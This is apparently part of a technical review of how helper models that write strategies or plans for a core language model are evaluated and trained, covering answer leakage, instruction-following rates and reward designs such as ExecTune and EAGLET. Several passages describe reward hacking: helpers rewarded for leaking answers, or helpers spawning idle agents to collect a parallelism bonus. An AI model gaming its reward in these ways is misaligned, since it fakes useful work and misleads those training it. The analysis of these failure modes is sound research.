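Removing numbers and partial results from an instruction tests whether it helped by giving away part of the solution. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two hints for an algebra problem. "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a method, while a hint that states the factorisation does the step for the model. The difference is easy to miss in practice. One of the paper's examples of a conceptual hint is for a problem that asks for the shorter diagonal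 of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and a result "just above 25". This nearly gives away the answer, which is exactly 25, because the cosine of the relevant angle is 5/7 and the diagonal squared is therefore 14² + 33² − 2 × 14 × 33 × 5/7 = 625.

Giving a model partial results can raise its accuracy by as much as papers credit to good guidance. In *H²R* (2026), eight models received the solution to one of two sub-questions before answering the main question. Accuracy rose by between 2.8% and 13.8% with one sub-question solved, and by between 0.7% and 17.4% with the other.

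The removal has to be thorough. When Farmanfarmaian masked the stated final answers in a set of wrong solutions, accuracy did not measurably change, but the same values could still appear earlier in the text. Removal can also damage a good instruction, such as "try n = 1, 2 and 3", which depends on its numbers. A fall in success after removal is therefore a reason to read a sample of the instructions, but it does not by itself prove leakage.

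Li and Goyal's other experiment shows how much leakage can distort a test of guidance. They took hard questions, which a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and started the model's reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's correct solution. On maths questions that were hard for all ten models tested, no model solved more than 9.2%. Even that rate is not clear evidence that the partial solutions helped, because a model could already have solved a hard question in one of eight attempts, or 12.5% of the time.

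On each model's own set of hard questions, success was higher, between 19.7% and 35.0%, but 10.2% to 26.9% of the supplied passages already contained the answer. With the longest passages, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 43.0% of its questions although 46.2% of the passages included the solution, so it sometimes failed even when it had been given the correct answer. The models stayed above 98% on questions they could already solve, so unfamiliar text was not the obstacle.

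For coding questions, Li and Goyal cut off the model's reasoning right after the passage and made it answer. DeepMath-1.5B scored 35.9% this way and 36.2% when it could continue reasoning, so reasoning beyond the passage added almost nothing. OpenThinker3-1.5B scored 35.1% and 49.4%, so its own reasoning added about 14 points. Li and Goyal conclude that with longer passages, answering immediately did at least as well for most models. In their results for the longest passages, this was true for only three of the seven models, though the other four lost no more than about five points by answering immediately.

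The same check would work well for helpers. The evaluator asks the core model to answer immediately, with no working, once with the instruction and once without it. If the instruction improves immediate answers as much as worked ones, it probably contains the solution.

### The unprompted following rate

Ruling out leakage still leaves the possibility that the core model would have used the recommended method anyway. The *unprompted following rate* measures this. It is the share of tasks on which the core model does what the instruction says without having seen it. To estimate it, the evaluator takes the outputs from the runs with no instruction and scores them against the instructions the helper wrote for those tasks. The part of following that is due to the helper is then

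rate when shown − rate when not shown

Suppose the core model's output matches 90% of the instructions when it sees them and 85% when it doesn't. Only 5 percentage points are due to the helper, which could have added at most 15. The 5 points are also a net figure. On 500 tasks, they amount to 25 tasks, but the instruction could have produced the behaviour on 40 and prevented it on 15.

Differences in percentage points can understate an instruction's influence when the baseline is close to 0% or 100%. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested how hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" affect answers to multiple-choice questions. They ran three small reasoning models 200 to 500 times on each question, with and without the hint. The hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), by about the same amount on average, at least when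 the answer's probability p without the hint was between 10% and 90%. For two of the models, even the dog hint raised the log-odds by at least 2. An increase of 2 takes a probability of 20% to 65%, a gain of 45 percentage points, but takes 90% only to 98.5%, a gain of 8.5 points.

On this scale, going from 85% to 90% is a shift of 0.46. The same shift would raise an unprompted rate of 30% to about 40%. The helper's influence in the example is therefore small by either measure. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for instructions about methods or for larger models, so it is best to report both rates and let readers convert them.

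Errors by the judge affect the difference in an unexpected way. If the judge's rates of marking followed instructions (h) and ignored ones (f) as followed are the same in both conditions, then

judge's difference = (h − f) × true difference

With h = 0.95 and f = 0.40, a true difference of 50 points shows up as 27.5. A lenient judge inflates a following rate but makes the helper's contribution look smaller. However, the two conditions may not be equally easy to judge, because a core model that has seen the instruction may repeat its wording, and a judge could mistake this for compliance. The judge should therefore not know which condition an output came from, and the evaluator should delete sentences that only restate the instruction.

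Xia and colleagues use a finer measure of the same kind, which they call *hint reliance*. For one output, it is the log-probability of that output with the hint minus its log-probability without it. Averaged over correct outputs, it equals

reliance = ln(success with hint / success without hint) + D

where D is never negative and measures how far the hint changes which correct solutions the model produces. It follows that success without the hint is at least success with the hint multiplied by e^(−reliance).

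Unlike a helper, they use hints only to train a model that will later work without them, so they penalise hints with high reliance. The penalty raised the trained models' average scores on maths benchmarks from 23.7% to 24.6% for one model and from 42.7% to 44.2% for another. An evaluator testing steering hopes to find high reliance, because it means the output would have been unlikely without the instruction. High reliance isn't sufficient evidence of steering, however, since a leaked answer also produces it. Calculating reliance exactly also requires probabilities that many APIs don't provide. A rough substitute is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two rates of following the instruction, which is 0.06 for 90% against 85%, and 0.98 for 80% against 30%.

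### Methods and outputs the core model would not choose

The clearest tests use instructions to do something the model almost never does unprompted. The strategy comparison by Liang and colleagues suggests one for geometry. Models favour coordinates there, so the instruction could be to add a line to the figure instead, which is a valid method but not their usual one. For the earlier bookshelf task, the instruction could be to sort both lists of titles and step through them together.

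The core model must be able to use the instructed method. Otherwise, the test can't distinguish a model that ignores the instruction from one that can't carry it out. This ability also matters in training. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), teaching a model to look for different approaches improved accuracy by 11.69 points on problems where it could carry out those approaches. On problems where only a stronger model could carry them out, the gain was 3.50 points and not distinguishable from zero.

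An experiment by Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, comes closest to what a helper needs. They gave six open-weight models puzzles that involve matching five items to five values, one each, with clues that leave two, four or six valid solutions. A model succeeds whichever valid solution it gives. Without further instruction, each model returned one solution far more often than chance would predict.

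Hou and Tang then told the models which items and values to try first, and to keep the first choice that led to a complete solution. They picked orders that led to a different solution from the ones the models would usually reach. The share of runs that gave the specified solution rose by 39 to 91 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 27 to 80 points on logic puzzles written in ordinary English. Specifying only the order of the values raised the share less, by 13 to 31 points in the three models tested.

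This design is useful for testing a helper because the final answer shows whether the model followed the instruction, even when the API hides the reasoning. The models could also find the alternative solutions, since the three main models found the remaining solution in 95% to 100% of runs on average when extra clues ruled out all the others.

In the same paper, Hou and Tang asked the models to choose at random among the valid solutions, a harmless instruction that the models failed to carry out. The variety of their answers changed by only −3 to +2 points on a scale that reaches 100% when every solution is equally common. A core model that follows one kind of instruction may therefore not follow another, so a test should include several kinds. The results show what core models can do with hand-written instructions on puzzles, but not what a trained helper gets them to do.

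Studies of misleading hints also use a known different output, but a wrong one. *Lie to Me* (2026) picks one wrong answer at random for each question and uses it in six kinds of hint, so that the hints can be compared. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) compares no hint, a correct hint and an incorrect one on the same questions. These designs show clearly that a hint influenced the model, but a model can be influenced by a hint without obeying it. Guo and colleagues found that two models moved towards a suggested answer by an average of 0.44 log-odds units even when the prompt said it came from a malicious actor trying to mislead them. The models also moved towards answers from a predictor that the prompt described as never right. They did respond to meaning, since "the answer is not (X)" lowered the log-odds of X by 3.1 and 1.5 units, but part of the effect seems to come from merely mentioning an answer.

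Hou and Tang's instructions avoid this problem because they name a search order but not the solution it leads to. If an instruction has to name the output, an evaluator can add a control prompt that mentions the output without asking for it.

### Correcting for instructions the core model ignores

Clinical trials have a similar problem. Patients are randomly assigned to a drug or a control group, but some assigned the drug never take it, and some in the control group get it elsewhere. Comparing patients who took the drug with those who did not is misleading because the two groups may differ in other ways, just as tasks on which the core model follows instructions may be easier. Comparing the groups as assigned avoids this bias, but the measured effect is smaller because it includes patients whose behaviour the assignment did not change.

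Imbens and Angrist (1994) showed how to recover the average effect for the people whose behaviour does change, whom Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996) call compliers. For a helper, showing the instruction corresponds to assigning the drug, and following it corresponds to taking the drug. Suppose that showing instructions at random raises the following rate from 0.30 to 0.80 and task success from 0.60 to 0.70. Then

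effect of following = (0.70 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20

If the instruction never stops the core model from using the prescribed method, the tasks fall into three groups. The core model does what the instruction says on 30% of tasks whether or not it sees the instruction, never does so on 20%, and does so only when it sees the instruction on the remaining 50%. The whole 10-point gain comes from this last group, so following the instruction raised success on those tasks by 20 points (10 / 0.5). This estimate doesn't measure the effect of following the instruction on the other tasks.

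*Framework for Instrumental Variables* gives a simpler version of the formula that divides by the treated group's instruction-following rate alone. It suits trials in which nobody in the control group can get the drug. Here it would give 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125, which is too low because the core model does what 30% of the instructions say without being given them.

The method depends on the *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that showing the instruction affects success only by making the core model follow it. Leakage breaks this assumption because a core model can copy an answer without using the method. Extra context breaks it too, if the added text makes the model work more carefully. Let d be the change in success that comes through such side routes. The calculation then gives

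ratio = true effect of following + d / (change in following rate)

If leaked answers account for 5 of the 10 points, the true effect is 0.10, not 0.20. If they account for all 10, following the instructions has no effect on success, yet the ratio is still 0.20. The same amount of leakage causes a larger error when the change in following is smaller. If the rate of following rises only from 85% to 90%, each point of success from leakage adds 0.20 to the ratio.

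Giving the control group a generic instruction instead of none removes most of the effect of extra context, and stripping out partial results removes some of the leakage. Judging errors need correcting before calculating the ratio. With the lenient judge described above, the measured change in following would be 0.275 instead of 0.50, and the ratio would be 0.36.

### A test plan for 500 tasks

The plan below needs 500 tasks that the helper did not see in training. The core model attempts each task seven times: with no instruction, with the helper's own instruction, and with each of the five substitutes that give the core model some text. That makes 3,500 calls to the core model, plus 500 attempts by the helper alone. For the unusual method and the different output, the evaluator chooses the target and the helper writes the instruction. Trying a hand-written version on a sample of tasks would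 show whether the helper or the core model caused a failure.

Using the same tasks in every condition makes the comparison much more precise. With 250 tasks in each of two separate groups and success rates around 65%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 8 points. When all 500 tasks appear in both conditions, the margin is

1.96 × √((g + l − (g − l)²) / 500)

where g is the share of tasks on which only the first condition succeeds and l is the share on which only the second does. If 20% of tasks change outcome, the margin is about 4 points.

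Running 100 tasks five times each gives less evidence than running 500 tasks once, because runs on the same task tend to agree. When all the supplied solutions were wrong, Farmanfarmaian had 220 comparisons, but they came from 55 problems, and one condition did better than the other on only about 20 of those problems.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance how small an effect would count as failure. An interval that includes zero shows only that the test did not detect an effect. The case against the helper is stronger when the whole interval lies below that threshold. The table sets the threshold at 10 points for following the helper's own instructions, 20 for following unusual ones, and 5 for task success. These thresholds are judgement calls, and the table's results are invented.

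| Comparison | Result | Difference and margin | Counts against the helper if the whole interval is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following its own instructions: shown or not shown | 90% or 85% | 5 ± 3.4 | 10 points: yes |
| Success: its instruction or a generic one | 70% or 64% | 6 ± 3.9 | 5 points: no |
| Success: its instruction without partial results or a generic one | 65% or 64% | 1 ± 3.9 | 5 points: yes |
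| Following an unusual method: shown or not shown | 22% or 10% | 12 ± 3.6 | 20 points: yes |
| Producing a different output: shown or not shown | 15% or 2% | 13 ± 3.2 | 20 points: yes |

The other two conditions are checks. If the helper alone does as well as the pair, the core model adds nothing. If the core model does much worse with an instruction from another task than with no instruction, the instruction from another task is an unsuitable baseline for measuring uplift.

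It is also worth adding a few tasks that the core model can solve only by using information in the instruction, to check that the test can detect an effect. Farmanfarmaian built such a task, whose answer was the sum of two values from two different solutions. The model scored 76.7% with the solutions and 0% without them.

The helper in the table beats a generic instruction by 6 points of accuracy, but nearly all of that gain disappears when the partial results are removed. The core model also seldom does anything it would not have done without the instruction. Most likely, the helper solves part of each task and the core model copies its work.

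## Training the helper: data, rewards and safeguards

A helper that solves part of each task for the core model may only be doing what its training rewarded. The methods below all train a helper on evidence of which instructions worked, but they differ in what counts as working. ExecTune, the most elaborate of them, collects instructions that the core model has already succeeded with, fine-tunes the helper to imitate them, and then improves the helper by reinforcement learning.

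### Collecting instructions that worked

ExecTune's training examples come from a loop between a strong model, the teacher, and the core model:

1. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads a problem together with its solution and writes a high-level strategy.
2. The core model attempts the problem with the strategy in its prompt.
3. A program checks the result against the answer key for maths, or runs unit tests for code.
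4. If the attempt fails, the teacher revises the strategy using the feedback, and the core model tries again. This can happen a few times.
5. Each strategy that passes becomes a training example, paired with its problem but not with the solution.

The helper, Qwen3-1.7B, then learns to write similar strategies from the problem alone. Lingam and colleagues argue that this training adapts the helper to the core model's abilities, whereas guidance that looks good to an expert may not help a weaker model.

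Passing the check shows only that the core model solved the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku solves about 71% of GSM8K problems unaided, so many strategies would pass even if it ignored them. Retries increase the number that pass this way. If the core model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt regardless of the strategy, the chance that at least one of four attempts passes is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

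The loop also encourages the teacher to leak the solution, because after a failure the surest way to get a pass is to put more of the solution into the strategy. The prompt tells the teacher to leave out the implementation, but traces of the solution may still reach the helper. In the published example about titles on a bookshelf, the trained helper writes that "the gold solution uses set intersection". The helper's system prompt mentions only the problem, so it probably learned this phrase from a teacher that could see the solution.

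The prompt also changes between collection and testing. When the core model tries out a coding strategy for the training set, its prompt instructs it to use the hints, but in the final evaluation it is free to choose another approach. A strategy that passed during collection may therefore have less influence in the final evaluation.

### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Lingam and colleagues support the collection step with a theorem about q, the core model's success rate with a given strategy. Suppose the core model tries each strategy K times and the strategy passes if the share of successes is at least a threshold τ. Let A be the share of the teacher's strategies that pass. Then for any margin η above zero,

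average q of accepted strategies ≥ (τ − η) · (1 − e^(−2Kη²) / A)

For the proof, a strategy is bad if its true success rate is τ − η or lower. A bad strategy can pass only if its observed rate exceeds its true rate by at least η. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent trials strays far from its true value, limits the chance of this to at most e^(−2Kη²). Bad strategies therefore make up at most e^(−2Kη²) / A of those accepted. The formula follows from assuming that these never succeed and that all other accepted strategies succeed at a rate of τ − η.

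The table works it out for a threshold of 0.8, a margin of 0.2 and an acceptance rate of 0.5.

| Trials per strategy | Chance that a bad strategy passes, at most | Share of accepted strategies that could be bad | Guaranteed average q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | All | None |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.60 |

The margin appears only in the analysis, so it can take whatever value gives the best guarantee. For 20 trials, the best margin is about 0.28, which raises the guarantee to 0.47.

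A single trial is still worth something, as a direct calculation that is not in the paper shows. With one trial, a strategy passes with probability q, so the accepted strategies have an average q of

mean + variance / mean

where the mean and variance describe q across all the teacher's strategies. An acceptance rate of 0.5 means that the mean is 0.5. If half the strategies succeed 90% of the time and half 10%, the variance is 0.16 and the accepted strategies average 0.82. If every strategy succeeds 50% of the time, they average 0.5 and the filter has achieved nothing. This is what happens when the core model ignores its instructions, because q is then the same for every strategy. The calculation probably describes ExecTune better than the theorem does, since the account of the experiments mentions only one solution per strategy.

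The theorem assumes that the teacher draws strategies from a fixed distribution, but revising strategies after failure violates this assumption because each revision depends on how the last attempt failed. A weaker version still holds if every revised strategy gets K fresh trials. With up to r rounds, a bad strategy has up to r chances to be accepted, so r · e^(−2Kη²) replaces e^(−2Kη²), and A becomes the chance that any round ends in acceptance. With four rounds and an A of 0.9, the guarantee is only 0.06 with 20 trials per round and 0.55 with 50.

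### ExecTune's reward

After fine-tuning, GRPO improves the helper in groups of eight instructions per task. For a single run of the core model, the reward is

reward = V · (R + β + γJ − κ · max(0, R₀ − R))

- *V* is the format gate. It equals 1 if a program finds a non-empty strategy between the right markers and within a length limit, and 0 otherwise. Lingam and colleagues added it because a helper could otherwise leave out the strategy and still collect a reward whenever the core model succeeded.
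- *R* is the task reward, such as 1 for a right answer.
- *β* is a small bonus for a valid format.
- *J* is a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for how useful and specific the strategy is. It drops to 0 if the strategy contains the final answer.
- *κ* sets the penalty for doing worse than the unaided core model, whose reward is R₀.

The paper's list of training settings omits the three weights. The table uses invented values for them (β = 0.1, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.5).

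| Case | V | R | R₀ | J | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no valid instruction block | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Right answer, given away by the instruction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Valid instruction turns a right answer into a wrong one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| Valid instruction, wrong answer with or without it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| Valid instruction, core model follows it, right answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
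| Valid instruction, core model ignores it, right answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.34 |

The last two rows are identical because no term checks whether the core model followed the instruction. The gate and the judge examine the helper's text, and R and R₀ depend on the result.

The leakage check can also fail to stop training from reinforcing leaked answers. Lingam and colleagues write that a judge score of 0 prevents this, but that score only removes γJ and leaves the task reward in place. Suppose that seven of the eight instructions for a hard problem are clean and fail, while the eighth gives away the answer. The leaking instruction earns 1.10 and the others earn 0.34, which gives it an advantage of +2.65, so training strongly favours it. They suggest an additional penalty as an equivalent option, but a penalty larger than the task reward would work where a zero judge score does not. Moving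 the leakage check into the gate V would be simpler.

GRPO mostly cancels out the penalty for harmful instructions. It compares instructions for the same task, so they can all share one R₀. On a task that the core model solves unaided, the penalty widens the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer from 1 to 1 + κ, but GRPO removes this increase when it divides by the standard deviation. If four instructions succeed, four fail and they are otherwise equal, their advantages are +1 and −1 with or without the penalty. The penalty only makes the outcome count for more relative to the judge's score. The format bonus also cancels out once every instruction in the group is valid.

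The paper's closing summary of the algorithm refers to a shorter reward, V · (R + β), which omits the judge and the penalty. With this version, a leaked answer gets the same reward as a good strategy. It is unclear which version produced the reported scores.

### Training on outcomes alone

Advisor Models rewards the helper only for the core model's final output, and Asawa and colleagues adapt the reward to each task. For software issues, where they aimed for speed, an unresolved issue earns 0 and a resolved one earns 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40. A fix in 20 steps therefore earns 0.75.

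Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the helper already writes sometimes, so the starting point matters. For book and film reviews, the helper's prompt included a hint to think about length. Without that hint, training reached the same reward but needed 20 passes over the data instead of five. Asawa and colleagues kept only the software issues that the core model had solved at least once in five unaided attempts, which cut that training set from 100 issues to 56.

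The tax calculation experiments used the three-step variant, in which the helper comments on the core model's first draft. The helper checks work instead of planning it, and it learned more effectively this way than in the two-step version. In use, this variant needs twice as many calls to the core model, but a single set of first drafts can be reused throughout training. The reward still depends only on the final answer, so a useless comment receives the full reward if the draft was already right and the core model leaves it unchanged.

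However, this variant makes it much easier to measure whether the core model follows the instruction. The core model writes its draft without the instruction, so comparing the draft with the revision shows whether the recommended change was already there and whether it appeared afterwards. Asawa and colleagues did not use the drafts this way. They also considered letting the core model decide when to consult the helper, but found that frontier models rarely consulted it.

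Some helpers direct several core models. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to divide each problem into at most five subtasks. The Conductor writes an instruction for each subtask, assigns it to a model such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decides which earlier answers that model can read. The reward is 0 if a program cannot parse the workflow, 0.5 if the workflow runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. After training on 960 problems, the Conductor averaged 77.27% over seven benchmarks, against 74.78% for GPT-5, the best single model.

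Some of that gain may come from picking the right model for each problem rather than from the wording of the instructions. A Conductor with three billion parameters learned to choose the same models in the same proportions as a larger version, but scored lower on a coding benchmark. Nielsen and colleagues compared the subtasks that the two versions wrote and attribute the larger one's higher score to better instructions. The versions may also have differed in how they ordered the work or shared answers, so this is only suggestive evidence that wording matters.

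None of these rewards measures executability as this report defines it. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) includes a reward for executability, but it only checks that each message follows an output template, so a well-formed request that no model could carry out would pass.

### Learning from better and worse instructions

Preference training needs only pairs of instructions for the same task, one better than the other. The usual method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which minimises

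loss = −ln σ( b · [ ln(π(z⁺) / π_ref(z⁺)) − ln(π(z⁻) / π_ref(z⁻)) ] )

z⁺ is the better instruction and z⁻ the worse one. π is the probability that the helper writes an instruction, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen earlier copy of the helper. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b is a constant. The loss falls as the helper becomes more likely than the copy to write the better instruction rather than the worse one.

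After initial training on GPT-4's guidance, the helper in Matryoshka Pilot writes its own guidance and revises it after failures, repeating the process several times for each task. Li and colleagues then pair guidance that led to a correct output with guidance that did not. After each round of training on these pairs, the improved helper writes guidance for new pairs and serves as the frozen copy for the next round.

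The gains from preference training depended on the task. On ALFWorld's household tasks, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the core model, success rose from 88.06% to 94.78% after one round and 95.52% after two. The second round's gain equals one more task solved out of 134. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 95.4% to 95.6% with GPT-4o mini, which had little room to improve.

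*MPO* (Meta Plan Optimization; Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2025) estimates each plan's quality more carefully. GPT-4o summarised successful runs into general plans, people corrected them, and an eight-billion-parameter helper learned to imitate the corrected plans. The helper then wrote five plans for each task, and a Llama model of the same size tried each plan five times. The plans with the highest and lowest average completion rates formed a pair.

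Averaging over five runs reduces the noise, but picking the plans with the highest and lowest averages brings some of it back. On a pass-or-fail task where all five plans have the same 50% success rate, there is a 99% chance that at least two of the averages differ. DPO would then learn from a pair ranked by chance, which probably slows the training more than it biases it.

The optimised plans raised GPT-4o's average score across ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, from 69.6 to 79.4. However, they lowered the performance of a Qwen model with three billion parameters. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this model was too weak at following instructions to use a plan, although they did not measure how well it followed them.

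They assessed what they call *followability* only after training, not as part of the reward. GPT-4o compared plans from before and after preference training and judged which were clearer and had more reasonable steps. It never saw an agent try to follow them, so followability here means how easy a plan looks to follow. The prompt also labelled each plan with the method that produced it, which may have influenced the judgement. GPT-4o preferred the optimised plans on followability, correctness and standard format.

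One of their examples shows what the training favoured. The task was to find two pillows and put them on the sofa. The earlier plan sent the agent to a side table, and the agent obeyed, but it repeatedly tried and failed to get there. The optimised plan began by telling the agent to go "to where the first pillow may be located", and the agent found both pillows on an armchair. This plan worked partly because it was so vague that any agent that completed the task would have followed nearly all of it.

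### Rewarding improvement over the unaided model

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, object that a capable agent can succeed in spite of a poor plan, which then earns a high reward. Their method, EAGLET, compares runs with and without the plan, using two versions of the same eight-billion-parameter model as core models. One is the ordinary release and the other has had training on the tasks. A filter first removes any teacher-written plan that makes either version do worse. The helper imitates the remaining plans, and GRPO follows. For each core model, the reward is

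(1 + a)^(n − m) if the agent completes more of the task with the plan than without it, and 0 otherwise

where n is the number of steps without the plan, m is the number with it, and a is 0.2. The helper receives the sum for the two core models, plus 1 for correct format. The step factor is powerful. A plan that brings success one step sooner than the unaided run ended earns 1.2, and one that brings it ten steps sooner earns 6.2.

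On pass-or-fail tasks, this reward is closer to outcome-only training than it appears. If the core model succeeds unaided, no plan can do better, so every plan earns 0. If it fails unaided, the reward depends only on whether the run with the plan succeeds and how quickly. Comparing the two runs is useful for selecting tasks where a plan could help, but it doesn't show that the plan did help. For example, a core model that ignores the plan and succeeds half the time by chance would fail without the plan and succeed with it in 25% of cases.

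With EAGLET's plans, GPT-5's average score across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and an online shopping simulation rose from 84.5 to 88.1, and the untrained Llama model's rose from 39.5 to 59.4. To test the reward, Si and colleagues trained another helper using a single core model's completion rate as the reward. With GPT-4.1 carrying out the plans on ALFWorld, that helper scored 81.5 and the full method scored 84.0. The difference is about seven of the 274 test tasks, and some of it may come from the full method's use of two core models instead of one.

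The next table separates what the helpers learned by imitation from what feedback on their own instructions added. All the scores are from ALFWorld.

| Method and core model | No helper | Imitation only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Pilot, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not reported | 88.1 | 95.5 |
| Meta Plan Optimization, GPT-4o | 83.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| Meta Plan Optimization, Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 43.3 | 52.2 |
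| Meta Plan Optimization, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 73.9 | 82.8 |
| EAGLET, GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |

Feedback helped in every case, while imitation alone slightly hurt the Qwen model. This supports ExecTune's idea that instructions should be tested on a core model, not only copied from an expert. The feedback for Meta Plan Optimization and EAGLET came from Llama models, but the plans also helped other core models, so the helpers learned more than what works for one model. However, the scores do not show whether the new instructions were easier to follow or gave better advice.

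The reward in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a term that multiplies the uplift a piece of reasoning gives a fixed core model by a quality score from a model that has no access to the outcome. A polished instruction that changes nothing would get no reward from this term, but it would still get γJ in ExecTune, which adds the quality score instead.

### Whether to reward following

The argument for rewarding instructions that the core model follows is that, when it ignores an instruction and succeeds anyway, all the rewards above except those based on improvement count the instruction as a success. Comparing the result with an unaided run removes only some of these errors. None of these rewards directly favors an instruction that the core model follows over one it ignores, so any obedience is a by-product.

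The core model's prompt can make failures harder to interpret. Asawa and colleagues tell the core model to follow the helper's guidance, while Xiong and colleagues tell it only that the plan may be helpful. If the core model is free to disregard the instruction, we can't tell from a failure whether the advice was bad or unused. A firmer prompt would be an easy improvement to try before changing the reward.

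A few researchers already reward plan-following, but they train the model that carries out the plan. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) scores how well each part of a research report covers the points in the plan, separately from the quality of the final answer. This reward trains the model that writes the report while the planner stays fixed, so the method can't be used when the report-writing model is available only through an API. In *Plan Before Search* (2026), one model writes a list of sub-questions and then works through them. It earns a reward for word overlap between each sub-question and its reasoning at that step. Any overlap above a threshold earns the full reward, so copying the plan word for word earns nothing extra. The reward applies only when the final answer is wrong, so following the plan never competes with getting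 the answer right.

The main argument against rewarding the helper when the core model follows its instructions is that trivial instructions would score well. The core model will always comply with "read the problem carefully", or with a description of what it already does. Helpers do learn such shortcuts during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes helpers that earned a bonus for parallel work by starting extra agents that did nothing useful. To counter this, the developers of Kimi, a Chinese language model, added a second reward based on finished subtasks, and reduced both it and the bonus to zero over the course of training.

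### A following reward that trivial instructions cannot earn

The unprompted following rate answers the objection about trivial instructions. If the core model would have done the same thing anyway, the helper should get no credit for its compliance. That leaves instructions that are unusual but pointless, such as starting the answer with a particular word, so the credit should also depend on uplift. The reward proposed here, which nobody has tested, does both:

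reward = V · (1 − L) · [ q + λ · max(0, e − e₀) · max(0, q − q₀) ]

V is the format gate, and L is 1 if the instruction leaks the answer. The success rate is q with the instruction and q₀ without it. The following rate is e, and the unprompted following rate is e₀. The table compares this reward, with λ = 2, with a naive reward that adds the following rate to the success rate. In every row the core model succeeds 60% of the time unaided, and the other figures are invented.

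| Instruction | q | e | e₀ | Naive reward, q + e | Proposed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Read the problem carefully" | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| "Start with the word *Solution*" | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| Good method, which the core model follows | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.70 | 1.08 |
| Good method, which it ignores while still improving | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Bad method, which it follows | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
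| The answer itself | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.95 | 0 |

The naive reward favours instructions that give away the answer and ranks a harmful instruction above a helpful one. The proposed reward ranks highest the good method that the core model follows. Because e₀ varies between instructions, even within a task, the proposed reward also avoids the cancellation that weakens ExecTune's penalty.

A helper could still exploit the reward by bundling a pointless directive, which raises e − e₀, with other text that raises q. Crediting each directive separately would prevent this. *COLLATOR* (2026) does something similar for workflows by changing one field, rerunning the workflow and crediting the field with the difference in reward. The equivalent for a helper is to delete one directive and rerun the core model. The helper might also learn to write instructions that the judge wrongly scores as followed,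 so the final evaluation should use a different judge.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Estimating rates takes several runs per instruction, and four runs would raise the 32,000 calls in Asawa and colleagues' example to 128,000. They rejected a similar averaging scheme as too expensive. The unaided runs add only 800 calls, four for each of the 200 tasks, because the same runs can serve for every instruction. But a judge would have to compare each instruction with eight outputs, which makes 256,000 verdicts. Applying the reward term for following instructions to a sample of tasks, or only late in training, would reduce the cost.

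Even this reward encourages following instructions only where doing so improves the result. Training for control would need tasks where the helper does not choose the target. A program could pick one of several valid methods at random, tell the helper which one, and give a reward only if the core model used that method and got the right answer. The random choice would stop the helper from settling on the method the core model already tends to use. Hou and Tang's puzzles would be a good start because a program could score both instruction-following and task success from the final answer.

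## Reading the reported gains from executability training

ExecTune is the fullest attempt so far to train a helper for executability, so its scores are the main evidence that such training works. Lingam and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as the helper throughout. The core model was Claude 3.5 Haiku for GSM8K's grade-school word problems and the older Claude 3 Haiku for programming.

They trained the coding helper on 800 problems from KodCode, a synthetic collection of programming tasks with unit tests. They tested it on held-out KodCode problems and on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems not used in training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

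| Condition | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core model alone | 70.89 | 68.69 | 73.17 |
| Core model with three solved examples | 75.97 | 75.25 | 68.67 |
| Untrained helper alone | 73.39 | 47.47 | 71.39 |
| Core model with untrained helper | 73.46 | 72.56 | 79.27 |
| Core model with fine-tuned helper | 81.05 | 76.73 | 84.15 |
| Core model with outcome-only helper | 84.61 | 79.29 | 79.88 |
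| Core model with ExecTune helper | 93.56 | 84.00 | 91.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.90 | 83.33 | 84.15 |

The fine-tuned helper is ExecTune's own helper before reinforcement learning, and the outcome-only helper follows the recipe of Asawa and colleagues.

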